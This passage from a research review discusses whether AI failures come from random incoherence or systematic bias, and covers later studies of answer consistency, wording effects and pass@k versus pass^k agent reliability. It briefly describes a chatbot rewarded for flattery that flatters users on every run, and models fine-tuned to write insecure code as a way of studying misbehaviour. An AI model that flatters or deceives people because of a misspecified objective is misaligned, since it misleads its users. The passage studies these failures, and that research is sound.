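Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. In a reply below RobertM's post, they said the word "coherence" had caused confusion and "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and their revised blog post describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They still regard its link with reasoning length as their most robust finding.

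Their analysis also leaves out an important source of bias, which is a training objective that differs from the intended one. They believe the two were close enough for the tasks they used. If an objective is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models become more capable, because better training removes the other errors and keeps this one. A chatbot rewarded for flattery, for example, would flatter its users on every run. They therefore conclude that research on badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

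### Newer models and repeated attempts

Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 questions that were clear and had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into incompatible positions. A model's 20 answers all agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

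Contradictions were far more common in models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data to study misbehaviour. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. Graham and colleagues restored consistency in both models they tested by mixing ordinary examples into the training data. Models fine-tuned on narrow data to misbehave may therefore be a poor guide to how a model with a stable wrong goal would behave.

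Graham and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to low, so their results do not test the finding about reasoning length. They also chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, so a low score does not show that a model is consistent elsewhere.

Consistency over repeated runs can also hide a dependence on wording. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, reports that repeated answers to the same wording were often identical, so averaging them could not remove the effect of the wording. If a model always says yes to one wording and no to an equivalent one, its answers have high variance over wordings even though they have none over runs.

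Researchers now commonly report two success rates for agents. *Claw-Eval* (2026) defines them as the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in k attempts (pass@k) and the share that it passes every time (pass^k). Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task, and another always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The first agent has a pass@3 of 99% and a pass^3 of 51%, while the second has 80% for both. Their average error is the same, but the incoherence is 0.8 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

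The gap can be large. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 planning and optimisation problems three times each. It solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 every time. Among the 34 hardest, it solved 11 at least once and one every time. Part of that difference is expected, since an agent that seldom succeeds is unlikely to succeed three times in a row.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested newer agents on multi-stage data-analysis tasks. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% at least once in three attempts and 31% in all three, so an operator who can check the results could gain from repeated attempts. In another group of 18 tasks, it solved none in three attempts, so repetition gained nothing.

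Many published scores would not show this difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that researchers often report only the average success rate, frequently from a single run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes additional measures, such as whether an agent takes similar actions each time and how much its costs vary. Two runs may succeed through different actions, which makes it harder for an auditor to check that the agent followed the rules.
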